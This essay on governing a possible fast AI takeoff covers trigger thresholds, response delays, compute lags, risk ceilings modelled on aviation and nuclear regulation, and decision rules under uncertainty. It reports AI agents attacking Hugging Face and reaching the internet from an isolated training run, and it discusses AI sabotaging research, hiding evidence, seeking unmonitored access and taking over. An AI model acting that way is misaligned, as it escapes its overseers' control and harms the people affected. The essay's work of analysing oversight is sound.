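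OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model can reach the Critical level in AI self-improvement, one of the tracked areas, either by being a superhuman research scientist or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. The second test would give very late warning of a fast takeoff, because OpenAI could not confirm that the trigger had been met until the faster pace had lasted for months. At five times the ordinary pace, a measure that used to double every four months would grow about 13-fold in three months.

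The wording of a trigger can also cause delay. In early 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its framework required after GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High level in cybersecurity. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) includes OpenAI's reply that the extra safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability. When progress is slow, a company has time to resolve such a dispute, but in a fast takeoff the time to respond might run out first. OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk doesn't rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting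 the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Google DeepMind's approach to safety margins is better suited to changes in the pace of progress. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework describes early warning tests with an alert threshold. A model that reaches the threshold may gain a dangerous capability before the next round of tests. If progress becomes too fast for the safety margin to be adequate, DeepMind may test more often or change the threshold. This should work if DeepMind notices the acceleration early, but if it relies on the past rate of progress, the margin will be somewhat too small for as long as progress is accelerating.

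In April 2026, DeepMind added another set of capability levels in some areas to its Frontier Safety Framework, in version 3.1. A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. DeepMind therefore chooses the trigger, runs the tests, and decides whether to respond at its own expense.

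### How long responses took in 2026

Several security incidents and one formal trigger in 2026 gave some idea of how long a company needs to respond to a warning sign. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face on July 11–13, and OpenAI traced the attack to them on July 20, nine days after it began. Hugging Face had already detected and disclosed the attack by then. In another case, OpenAI told Australia on September 10 about access to a Medicare portal on June 18, 84 days earlier.

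The nine days include the time OpenAI took to discover who was responsible. The 84 days, however, run until it informed a government, and it may have learned of the access much sooner. Neither figure measures how quickly OpenAI would notice a jump in its AI's research ability, which it deliberately tests for.

OpenAI's decision about its model Astra is a closer parallel. In early August, preliminary test results were strong enough that the company couldn't rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. The decision took about three weeks, but by August 10 OpenAI had already paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. A company can remove much of the decision delay by acting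 as soon as it can no longer rule out that its AI has met the trigger.

OpenAI has also become faster at detecting dangerous behaviour. In September, one of its models reached the internet from a training run that was supposed to be isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI says its new system can stop a run within 35 seconds of someone giving the instruction, but this doesn't shorten the time people need to decide whether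 to give it.

These delays would matter little in a takeoff that lasted a year. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow by only about 5 percent in nine days and 60 percent in 84 days. At ten times that pace, it would grow 1.7-fold in nine days and about 120-fold in 84. The incidents don't show how long the delay would be in a takeoff. A company might be more alert by then, and AI could help it investigate. But it would also have to make a more expensive decision than stopping one training run, and its AI might be trying to hide the evidence.

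### Three ways to slow down

A trigger is useful only if the company or government has an effective response ready. Lifland and colleagues describe four ways for the American government to slow AI development at home: a numerical ceiling on risk, and restrictions on training, on computing power, and on the models that companies may use for research.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models, which would leave none for training new ones. Lifland and colleagues think the government could do this today with little preparation. They see it as a stopgap, partly because companies could still make existing models more efficient to run and generate data in advance for use after the pause.

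Instead of a full pause, the government could require AI companies to devote minimum shares of their computing power to particular uses. In one version, at least 70 percent would go to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making AI more capable. A company could try to evade the limit by having a customer generate training data and then buying it. Lifland and colleagues would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of how customers use their models.

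Safety research often makes AI more capable as well, so an inspector would struggle to tell it from research meant to improve capabilities. Companies would therefore have to publish nearly all the code and results from the computing power they reserve for safety. A company that secretly used this share to improve its models would pay for all of the work and then give the benefits to its competitors. But companies might leave their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. Lifland and colleagues suggest reserving about 5 percent of computing power at first and raising the share once the rules work.

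Under both measures, companies give up computing power whether or not a takeoff comes. The minimum shares also provide most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak. Lifland and colleagues would rather have that time late in a takeoff, when the danger is greater and more capable AI could help with safety research.

### Why a lag matters more in a fast takeoff

Their third option comes closer to this. Companies could train new models and sell them to the public, but could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The most advanced model therefore could not help build its successor straight away.

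The effect depends on the speed of takeoff. Suppose each new model takes as much research as people could do in 12 months without AI, and a company has just finished its first model that speeds up research. In a fast takeoff, successive models might make research 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times as fast, while in a slow one they might make it 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 times as fast.

| | Sixth model arrives, no lag | Sixth model arrives, nine-month lag | Delay caused by the lag |
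|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 11.6 months | 26.3 months | 14.6 months |
| Slow takeoff | 46.7 months | 50.2 months | 3.5 months |

The lag more than doubles the length of the fast takeoff but makes the slow one only about 7 percent longer. In both cases the company has to work with an older model, which is nearly as good as the newest one if AI is improving slowly, but if AI is improving quickly, the newest model would be many times more useful for research. The lag also gives people more time at the end of the fast takeoff, when the sixth model arrives about ten weeks after the fifth instead of 11 days.

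Lifland and colleagues think that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself may accept a lag because they expect it to have little effect. The lag works much like an if-then plan without a trigger. Nobody has to notice that a takeoff has begun, because the restriction tightens automatically as progress speeds up. The lag also delays the point at which the AI doing the research could sabotage that research or give its own goals to the next model.

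A much shorter lag would achieve less. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve future ones, and said that Anthropic would begin with 14 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because companies could keep using their previous model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might give an extra year or two. In the invented fast takeoff, a two-month wait would also cause a delay of just over four months.

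A lag, however long, doesn't stop a company from training a model far more capable than expected, which might be dangerous even if nobody used it for research. Auditors would also have to decide which uses of AI count as AI research. A strict rule would keep the best models out of safety research, and DeepMind's plan depends on those models in a fast takeoff. Lifland and colleagues would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them.

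### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection is that China would overtake the United States. Lifland and colleagues estimate that American companies are four to eight months ahead. If they stopped, China would need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. The United States could therefore slow down and speed up again if China came close. Lifland and colleagues also argue that American companies' security is too weak to keep China from stealing their models, so a country that raced ahead might soon lose its lead anyway.

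On these numbers, slowing down at home gains about a year at most. An extra year would help greatly in a takeoff that would otherwise last four months, if the government used it when AI was most dangerous. If the government slowed down too early, it might use up its lead before takeoff started. A government that doesn't know when takeoff will begin has some reason to save its lead. This is another advantage of a restriction that has little effect until progress accelerates.

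People also disagree about how far to go. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are great. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Casar's objection to a mere slowdown is strongest if safety researchers couldn't use the extra months well, because a slower takeoff would then postpone a catastrophe without making it less likely.

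IFP mainly worries that slowing down needlessly could reduce economic growth and delay cures for diseases. Its threshold plan would move computing power and staff away from the most dangerous automated research and towards safety work or new uses of existing AI. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

### Preparing before the trigger

Preparation shortens the part of the delay that comes after the decision. Suppose a three-month delay includes two months to appoint auditors, agree on what they may inspect, and write the rules. If a government did most of this beforehand and cut the two months to two weeks, the total delay would fall to about a month and a half. At ten times the ordinary pace, AI would improve about 13-fold before the response took effect, instead of 180-fold.

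IFP thinks some preparation is worthwhile even for a government that considers a dangerous takeoff unlikely. It expects that if there is no careful plan when the danger becomes obvious, people will demand crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres. It wants preparations that would cost little, or have clear benefits, even if AI never automates its own research. Its recommendations include at least $84 million a year for the federal centre that evaluates AI, and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify how its owners use the chips. The evaluation centre could also help the government deal with AI-assisted cyberattacks, whatever the speed of takeoff.

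Lifland and colleagues go further and want governments to try out the actual restrictions. Their preferred trial would require companies to use 5 to 20 percent of their computing power for published safety research. Anthropic's 14-day wait is also such a trial. The delay is short, but Anthropic can use it to learn how to separate AI research from other work before it needs a longer delay.

Lifland and colleagues are confident that a government should slow development sharply by the time AI can replace a company's programmers, a point that their group's median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree with each other about whether it should start now. If a government waits, it may change its mind, or AI may pass more dangerous milestones before people agree that it has reached this one. Starting early also makes it easier to extend the restrictions later. But an early start slows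 AI mostly before takeoff and lengthens takeoff by less, so it helps least if most of the danger comes near the end of takeoff.

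## Numerical limits on total risk

The rules described so far mostly restrict how capable AI may become or how quickly it may improve. A government could instead limit the danger by setting a *risk ceiling*, the highest probability of catastrophe that a developer may create in a given period. The ceiling would also determine which scenarios a developer's plan has to withstand.

### The risk budget

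A limit on total risk applies to all the scenarios combined, so a developer may leave a scenario unprotected only if its *p* × *f* is no more than the limit minus the risk from the other scenarios. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and the plan would fail in 90 percent of fast takeoffs. Even if the plan were perfectly safe in every other scenario, the developer could ignore fast takeoff only if its probability was below about 1.1 percent, because 0.011 × 0.9 is about 0.01. If the other scenarios accounted for half of the limit, the cut-off would fall to about 0.56 percent.

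The same calculation gives the highest failure rate that a plan may have in a fast takeoff. These figures assume that no other scenario uses any of the budget:

| Probability of fast takeoff | Highest permitted *f*, limit of 1% | Highest permitted *f*, limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 20% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 100% |
| 25% | 4% | 40% |
| 50% | 2% | 20% |

Under a 1 percent limit, a developer therefore has to protect well against any moderately probable fast takeoff. A 10 percent limit leaves more choice. In the three-scenario example, slow and middling takeoff contribute 7.5 percentage points of total risk, which leaves 2.5 points for fast takeoff. Fast takeoff has a probability of 10 percent, so the plan's failure rate in that scenario would have to fall from 90 to 25 percent. Alternatively, the developer could leave the risk from fast takeoff at 9 points and reduce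 the other two scenarios to a combined 1 point. Under a 5 percent limit, the developer would have to reduce the risk from fast takeoff, because those 9 points alone exceed the limit.

A developer can't avoid the limit by dividing fast takeoff into smaller scenarios. Twenty variants with a probability of 0.5 percent each would all fall below the 1.1 percent cut-off, but together they would contribute 9 points. For the same reason, a regulator who sets a separate limit for each danger has to make the limits stricter as the list of dangers grows. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American rocket launches. Regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million, which is about the same total.

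### Aviation

Aviation has the best-known limit of this kind. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness, an industry body, derives this number from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems combined. If about 100 failures could cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of that total, or one in a billion per flight hour.

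Engineers can check a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours without flying an aircraft for that long. They measure how often single components fail and calculate how often those components would fail together. If two components each fail once in 32,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

Some requirements do not depend on these probabilities, however. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), engineers must assume that any single component may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and the aircraft must still be able to land. They must also assume that further failures will follow during the same flight, and protect against them, unless someone shows that the combination is extremely improbable.

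The aviation rule therefore reverses the burden of proof in the LessWrong thread about OpenAI, where the critic was expected to show that a fast takeoff deserved attention. Under the rule, OpenAI would have had to plan for a fast takeoff until it showed that one was extremely improbable. It could hardly have shown that, because the published forecasts closest to a one-year takeoff are between 20 and 30 percent.

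### Nuclear power and the Fukushima disaster

Nuclear regulators combine numerical targets with a list of *design-basis accidents*, which a plant's safety systems must be able to handle, such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. For accidents not on the list, regulators traditionally asked operators to limit the damage but did not hold them to the same standard.

A list doesn't show how much risk remains, so regulators also consider the total chance of damage to the reactor core from all causes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. If each of the world's 400 or so reactors only just met it, core damage would occur somewhere about once every 25 years.

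TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, had prepared the plant for a tsunami about 6 metres high, and it had little protection against much higher waves. In March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site and knocked out most of the backup power for the cooling systems, and three reactor cores melted.

Suppose that a wave this high strikes such a plant once in 1,000 years and always melts a core. It would add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly risk of a meltdown, which is ten times the American benchmark for all causes combined. Comparing the two numbers would have shown that TEPCO should not have left the wave off its list. TEPCO calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but by 2011 it had built no defence against one that high.

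American regulators later required plants to keep portable pumps and generators that could cool a reactor no matter what had disabled its regular systems, so they are useful even in accidents that nobody has listed. A tested way to shut down AI training has the same advantage, because developers don't have to predict correctly why they will need it.

Koessler and colleagues describe two limits that British nuclear regulators use. A plant is unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if the risk is below 1 in a million. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This stops operators from treating the upper limit as an allowance. Under the same rule, an AI developer with a total risk of 0.8 percent and a limit of 1 percent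 would still have to adopt a cheap precaution against fast takeoff if it cut the total by 0.3 percentage points.

### Floods and national emergencies

Dutch flood standards use almost the same multiplication as *p* × *f*. The government wants to ensure that, by 2050, nobody living behind the country's main dykes has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. That chance is the probability of a flood multiplied by the probability that the flood kills a given resident. If a flood would kill 1 percent of the residents, it may happen at most once in 1,000 years. If it would kill 0.1 percent, once in 100 years would meet the goal, though the government may set a stricter standard if a flood would do great economic damage. For floods that overwhelm the dykes, the Dutch rely on evacuation and on careful choices about where and how to build.

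The British government plans for national emergencies without a numerical limit of this kind. For each danger, officials describe a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely ones. They leave anything worse to general emergency arrangements. A fast takeoff with a probability of 20 or 30 percent would surely count as plausible, but the method sets no probability below which officials may exclude a scenario. Preparing for one bad scenario may also help little in another. The official inquiry into Covid-19 concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans concentrated on influenza.

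AI regulators can't simply copy a number from one of these fields, because the accepted risks vary so widely. According to Koessler and colleagues, the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some rules also give absurd limits for much larger disasters. The Dutch nuclear regulator allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, and makes the limit 100 times stricter each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. For a disaster that killed all 8 billion people alive, the limit would be about 2 in 10²³ per year, which is so low that nobody could show that an AI company met it.

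### Risk limits for AI

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could use probabilities of harm, but they have mostly used capability thresholds, which don't limit how much danger may remain after a company adds safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites the phrase "meaningful uplift", which companies use for help in making biological weapons. Such help is a real danger, but the phrase doesn't define how much is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 0 percent on whether it expressed its tolerance for risk even partly in numbers.

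Koessler and colleagues want companies to use a limit on risk to choose their capability thresholds. A company would first decide what probability and severity of harm it could accept. It would then trace how a capability could lead to that harm, and estimate the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. For example, suppose the limit is 1 percent per year. Suppose also that once AI can automate the company's research, there is a 5 percent chance of a fast takeoff within a year, and that the company's safeguards would fail in 40 percent of such takeoffs. The risk would then be 2 percent, so the company would have to at least halve the failure rate before letting its AI reach that level.

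A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. It also lets the company compare its spending on different dangers. But Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable for companies to base decisions on them alone. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and treat risk limits as one consideration among several. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, instead of stopping automatically.

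Experts seem to share this caution. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, report the views of 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society, who answered in the autumn of 2024. The experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within a limit | 1.44 |
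| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk limits should inform decisions to release AI | 1.22 |
| Companies must not release AI that exceeds a limit | 0.00 |
| Companies alone should set the thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts thus wanted a defined level of unacceptable risk but were evenly balanced on whether exceeding it should block a release. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to the unreliability of the estimates. They also caution that the survey never asked whether thresholds were a good idea and may have implied that they were.

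The European Commission has gone somewhat further in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. They must define measurable risk levels based on capabilities, and justify why their criteria keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable. They must also add a safety margin to allow for AI improving after the assessment, tests underestimating a model, and people circumventing safeguards.

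The duty to consider overall risk is the closest the code comes to a risk budget, but it sets no numerical limit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable, though they must choose in advance. Two companies could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same model and both comply. The safety margin gives regulators some grounds to object to a plan that works only in a slow takeoff, because a company must allow for AI improving after its tests. The company again decides how large an improvement to allow for.

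Companies also disagree about what to count. Many measure only *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that they use different baselines. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company's baseline includes the AI it expects from competitors, all of them may behave recklessly because they expect the others to. They recommend using marginal risk for dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, but not for new ones, such as AI escaping human control. The relevant figure for a fast takeoff that ends in an AI takeover is therefore the total risk.

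A lack of evidence has so far limited efforts to put numbers on AI risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing limits for AI misuse on expected harm, but concludes that there is too little evidence to set a numerical limit for biological weapons. Evidence about an AI takeoff is even harder to get, because researchers can test whether AI helps people with laboratory work but can't run a takeoff as an experiment.

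### One percent a month

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project nonetheless suggest that the American government could require each AI company to keep the existential risk it incurs below 1 percent per month. They mean the risk that people permanently lose control of their future and possibly die out.

Each company would have to make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Outside assessors, with as much access as employees, would then estimate the company's *hazard*, the chance that its work will cause a catastrophe in the coming month if none has happened yet. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates. The assessors would have to anticipate failures, since nobody can learn from an irreversible one.

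Lifland and colleagues illustrate the limit with their example of an 18-month takeoff, which they suppose would have a 75 percent chance of ending in an AI takeover at full speed. With safety cases, the United States might reduce this to about 40 percent and still stay ahead of China. If three companies each have a hazard of 1 percent for 18 months, the world has to get through 54 company-months, each with a 99 percent chance of passing safely. The chance of catastrophe is then

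1 − 0.99⁵⁴ = 0.42

This matches the 40 percent in the example, apart from rounding. Adding the monthly risks would give 54 percent, which is too high because a later month matters only if no earlier one has ended in catastrophe. A 75 percent risk spread over the same 54 company-months would mean a monthly hazard of about 2.5 percent, so the ceiling would reduce the monthly hazard by about 60 percent.

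The total depends on how long takeoff lasts. Safety cases would probably slow AI down, but Lifland and colleagues don't estimate by how much. If three companies stayed at the ceiling for two years instead of 18 months, the total would rise to about 52 percent. It would reach 66 percent after three years and 75 percent, the same as in the full-speed takeoff, after 46 months. Companies might stay well below the ceiling in most months, but a monthly limit doesn't require this. The total also rises with the number of companies. If six companies took part for 18 months, the government would have to halve each one's limit to keep the total at 42 percent.

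A monthly ceiling can even permit a plan with no protection against a fast takeoff. Suppose a company's AI has a 25 percent chance of beginning a fast takeoff within three years, the chance is the same each month until it happens, and the plan would fail in 90 percent of takeoffs. A takeoff then has about a 0.8 percent chance of beginning each month, which makes the monthly risk about 0.7 percent. The company would meet the 1 percent ceiling every month, yet fast takeoff would add 22.5 percentage points to its total risk over the three years. A government that wants protection against moderately probable scenarios therefore needs to limit total risk as well as monthly risk.

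Lifland and colleagues expect less danger early in takeoff and more later, so in practice they would set the monthly maximum above 1 percent. For example, three companies could each have a hazard of 0.2 percent a month for 15 months and 5 percent a month for the last three, and the total risk would still be about 42 percent. The government would then have to approve months in which each company had a 1 in 20 chance of causing a catastrophe.

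Even 1 percent is enormous by the standards of aviation, as Lifland and colleagues acknowledge. It is about 14 in a million per hour, or 14,000 times the limit for a single type of aircraft failure, and the harm would be far greater. The number is so high because they based it on what the United States could achieve alone, without falling behind China. Regulators in other fields have usually based limits on the risks people already accept, limits in similar industries, or occasionally costs and benefits. A ceiling based on feasibility may be the best available, but meeting it wouldn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

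The limit may also have no effect if the assessors are more optimistic. If they put the chance of takeover under full-speed development at 10 percent instead of 75, each company's hazard would be about 0.2 percent, and all three could continue as before.

Despite these problems, Lifland and colleagues prefer a well-run risk ceiling to their other ways of slowing AI development, because it rewards whatever makes AI safer. A company might use algorithms that are only a tenth as efficient but easier to control, or spend more on monitoring its AI, and could advance when its safety case was strong. To stay below the ceiling, it would probably also need plans for a training run that produces a far more capable AI than expected, and for an AI caught trying to gain unmonitored access to a data centre. The assessors would have to be confident that the company would follow those plans, so the company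 would have a reason to prepare for a fast takeoff.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

AI has no record of catastrophes from which to calculate a failure rate. To confirm from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the hazard was no more than 1 percent per company per month, regulators would need about 298 company-months without a catastrophe, which would take three companies more than eight years. Even then, the record wouldn't cover the more capable AI that came next. Aviation engineers avoid a similar problem by testing components, but AI developers don't understand their systems well enough to calculate the failure rate of the whole from its parts.

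Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses and smaller harms. OpenAI's security incidents in 2026 are useful data of this kind because they show how often its containment failed and how quickly staff noticed, but they provide much less information about the chance that a failure would end in a takeover.

Lifland and colleagues also expect companies to pressure the assessors by arguing that their AI is safe, and they find it hard to imagine an institution that could easily resist this. A government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that the assessors' judgement was biased. It is easier to catch a company breaking a simple limit on computing power than one breaking a limit on total risk. Assessors would have little existing practice to build on, since the risk report that METR prepared with the companies' cooperation contains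 no numerical estimates.

One remedy from Koessler and colleagues is to divide a danger into steps and have different people estimate each, so that nobody controls the final number. This limits the influence of one biased assessor, but doesn't correct a bias they all share. If five assessors each estimate the probability of their step at 40 percent instead of 50, the combined estimate falls from about 3 percent to about 1 percent.

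A precise limit may also make the estimates look more reliable than they are. Suppose three assessors put a company's risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 3 percent. The company would exceed the limit if the government used the average, 1.2 percent, but would pass easily if it used the middle estimate. The government would have to choose a rule in advance, and that choice could affect the result more than anything in the company's safety case.

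Precise probability estimates matter less for the scenarios that are hardest to plan for. If a fast takeoff has a probability of 25 percent and the plan would fail in 90 percent of such cases, the scenario adds 22.5 percentage points to total risk. The plan then exceeds a 1 percent limit unless that estimate is more than 22 times too high. Even if the probability of a fast takeoff were 5 percent, the estimate would have to be more than four times too high. But a lenient limit requires more precise estimates. The plan in the three-scenario example meets a 20 percent limit, but would exceed it if fast takeoff had a probability of 15 percent instead of 10 and slow takeoff were correspondingly less likely.

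Koessler and colleagues point out that AI companies already decide how much risk is acceptable each time they train or release a model, so a company that refuses to set a number is still making that decision. A developer that believes the figures in the last paragraph and goes ahead without protection against a fast takeoff is accepting a risk of at least 22.5 percent, even if it never calculates that figure. If it had to publish the number, its employees, customers and government could object.

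They would still need a way to decide what number to accept instead. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical tests for AI in uses such as medical triage, argues that engineers and companies cannot set this number because it requires a public decision that no major jurisdiction has yet made.

A bad risk limit can be worse than none if companies treat it as permission. Lifland and colleagues worry that a poorly run system of risk assessments would displace rules that are harder to manipulate, such as limits on computing power. A government can reduce this danger by making companies obey those rules even when their risk estimates are low. It would lose some of the risk limit's flexibility, but a mistaken estimate would no longer be enough to let a dangerous project go ahead.

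## Guarantees when the probabilities are unknown, and what they cost

A limit on total risk works only if someone can put a probability on each scenario. For a fast takeoff, the published estimates range from about 20 to 60 percent, and nobody can check them before a takeoff happens. A planner who trusts none of them can use a decision rule that needs no probabilities, or look for a plan that does acceptably whichever estimate is right. In the most likely future, such a plan usually does somewhat worse than one designed for that future.

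### Three ways to choose between two plans

The losses in this table are invented. Plan 1 is the developer's plan from the earlier example, which relies on finding and correcting mistakes, and Plan 2 slows development from the start. The losses are in percentage points of catastrophe risk, with other harms converted into the same unit. For example, a planner who would accept an extra percentage point of catastrophe risk to avoid a certain delay in medical research counts that delay as one point.

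| Scenario | Probability | Loss, Plan 1 | Loss, Plan 2 | Regret, Plan 1 | Regret, Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 70% | 5 | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| Middling takeoff | 20% | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Fast takeoff | 10% | 90 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Expected loss | | 16.5 | 18.1 | | |
| Largest value | | 90 | 40 | 50 | 10 |

A plan's *expected loss* is calculated like its total risk, but also includes the other costs. Plan 1 has the lower expected loss, at 16.5 points compared with 18.1.

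Under *maximin*, short for maximizing the minimum, the planner ignores the probabilities and compares only each plan's worst outcome. Plan 1 could lose 90 points and Plan 2 only 40, so the planner picks Plan 2.

*Minimax regret* also ignores the probabilities, but it compares each plan with the best plan for the same scenario. A plan's regret is the number of points by which it falls short of that best plan. Plan 2 has a regret of 10 points in a slow takeoff, where Plan 1 is best, and Plan 1 has a regret of 50 points in a fast takeoff, where Plan 2 is best. The planner picks the plan whose largest regret is smaller, which is again Plan 2.

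Maximin and minimax regret can disagree. Suppose the developer could also halt all work on AI, at a loss of 39 points in every scenario. Maximin would select halting, because Plan 2 loses 40 points in a fast takeoff. But halting would lose 24 more points than Plan 2 in a slow takeoff, to save one point in a fast one. Minimax regret would still select Plan 2, since halting is 34 points worse than Plan 1 in a slow takeoff. Minimax regret is the more reasonable rule here, because it includes the loss from a precaution when the worst doesn't happen.

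Even for someone who uses expected loss, the choice between Plans 1 and 2 depends on a small difference in probability. Let *q* be the probability of a fast takeoff, and keep slow takeoff 3.5 times as likely as middling takeoff. The average loss when takeoff isn't fast is then about 8.3 points for Plan 1 and 15.7 for Plan 2, so the expected losses are

Plan 1: 8.3(1 − *q*) + 90*q*

Plan 2: 15.7(1 − *q*) + 40*q*

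The two plans are equal when *q* is about 13 percent. That is below the forecasters' estimates but above the 1 to 5 percent that one LessWrong commenter gave. At 20 percent, Plan 2 is better by about 4 points, and at 30 percent by about 10. A planner who accepts the forecasts closest to a one-year takeoff would therefore choose Plan 2 without a special rule for unknown probabilities.

A planner who trusts only a range for *q* can apply minimax regret to the probabilities instead of the scenarios. If *q* could be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent, Plan 2 is the safer choice, because its expected loss is at most 4.5 points higher than the better plan's, while Plan 1's could be 21 points higher. If the planner could rule out anything above 20 percent, Plan 1 would be slightly safer, so even a rough upper limit on the probability is useful.

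### Changing the plan instead of choosing one

*Robust decision making*, developed at the American research organisation RAND, is a method for improving a plan when experts can't agree on the probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts test a proposed plan in many simulated futures and look for what the failures have in common. They then revise the plan to address that weakness and test it again. Decision-makers can see which weaknesses remain and what it would cost to remove them.

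In this method, probabilities matter mainly at the end. Analysts work out how likely a fast takeoff would have to be to change the decision, without having to say how likely it is. In the invented table, that threshold is about 13 percent.

Plan 1 does badly only when there is no time to correct mistakes, so the analysts could add a tested way to shut down training and a team with the authority to use it. Suppose the revised plan loses 6, 19 and 55 points in slow, middling and fast takeoffs. Its expected loss is lower than Plan 1's if the probability of a fast takeoff is above about 1.6 percent, and lower than Plan 2's if it is below about 31 percent. Someone who puts that probability at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 30 percent could therefore agree on the revised plan. Under minimax regret, the analysts would still choose Plan 2, because its largest regret is 10 points, compared with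 15 for the revised plan. A real shutdown procedure might also help less or have greater drawbacks than this one.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026) applies similar ideas to AI, recommending strategies that do reasonably well across many plausible futures. It compares the problem to military planning, where planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is, because such a war is plausible, would have grave consequences and takes a long time to prepare for. Language models wrote most of the paper's first draft, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

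Sarma and colleagues, who write mostly about when AGI will arrive, separate measures that are useful whenever it arrives from those that make sense only on some timelines. Governments would benefit on any timeline from technical experts, the ability to test AI systems, and ways of tracking progress. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense only if it isn't. For security, they recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building a testing centre too early is a much smaller mistake than having none when a dangerous capability appears.

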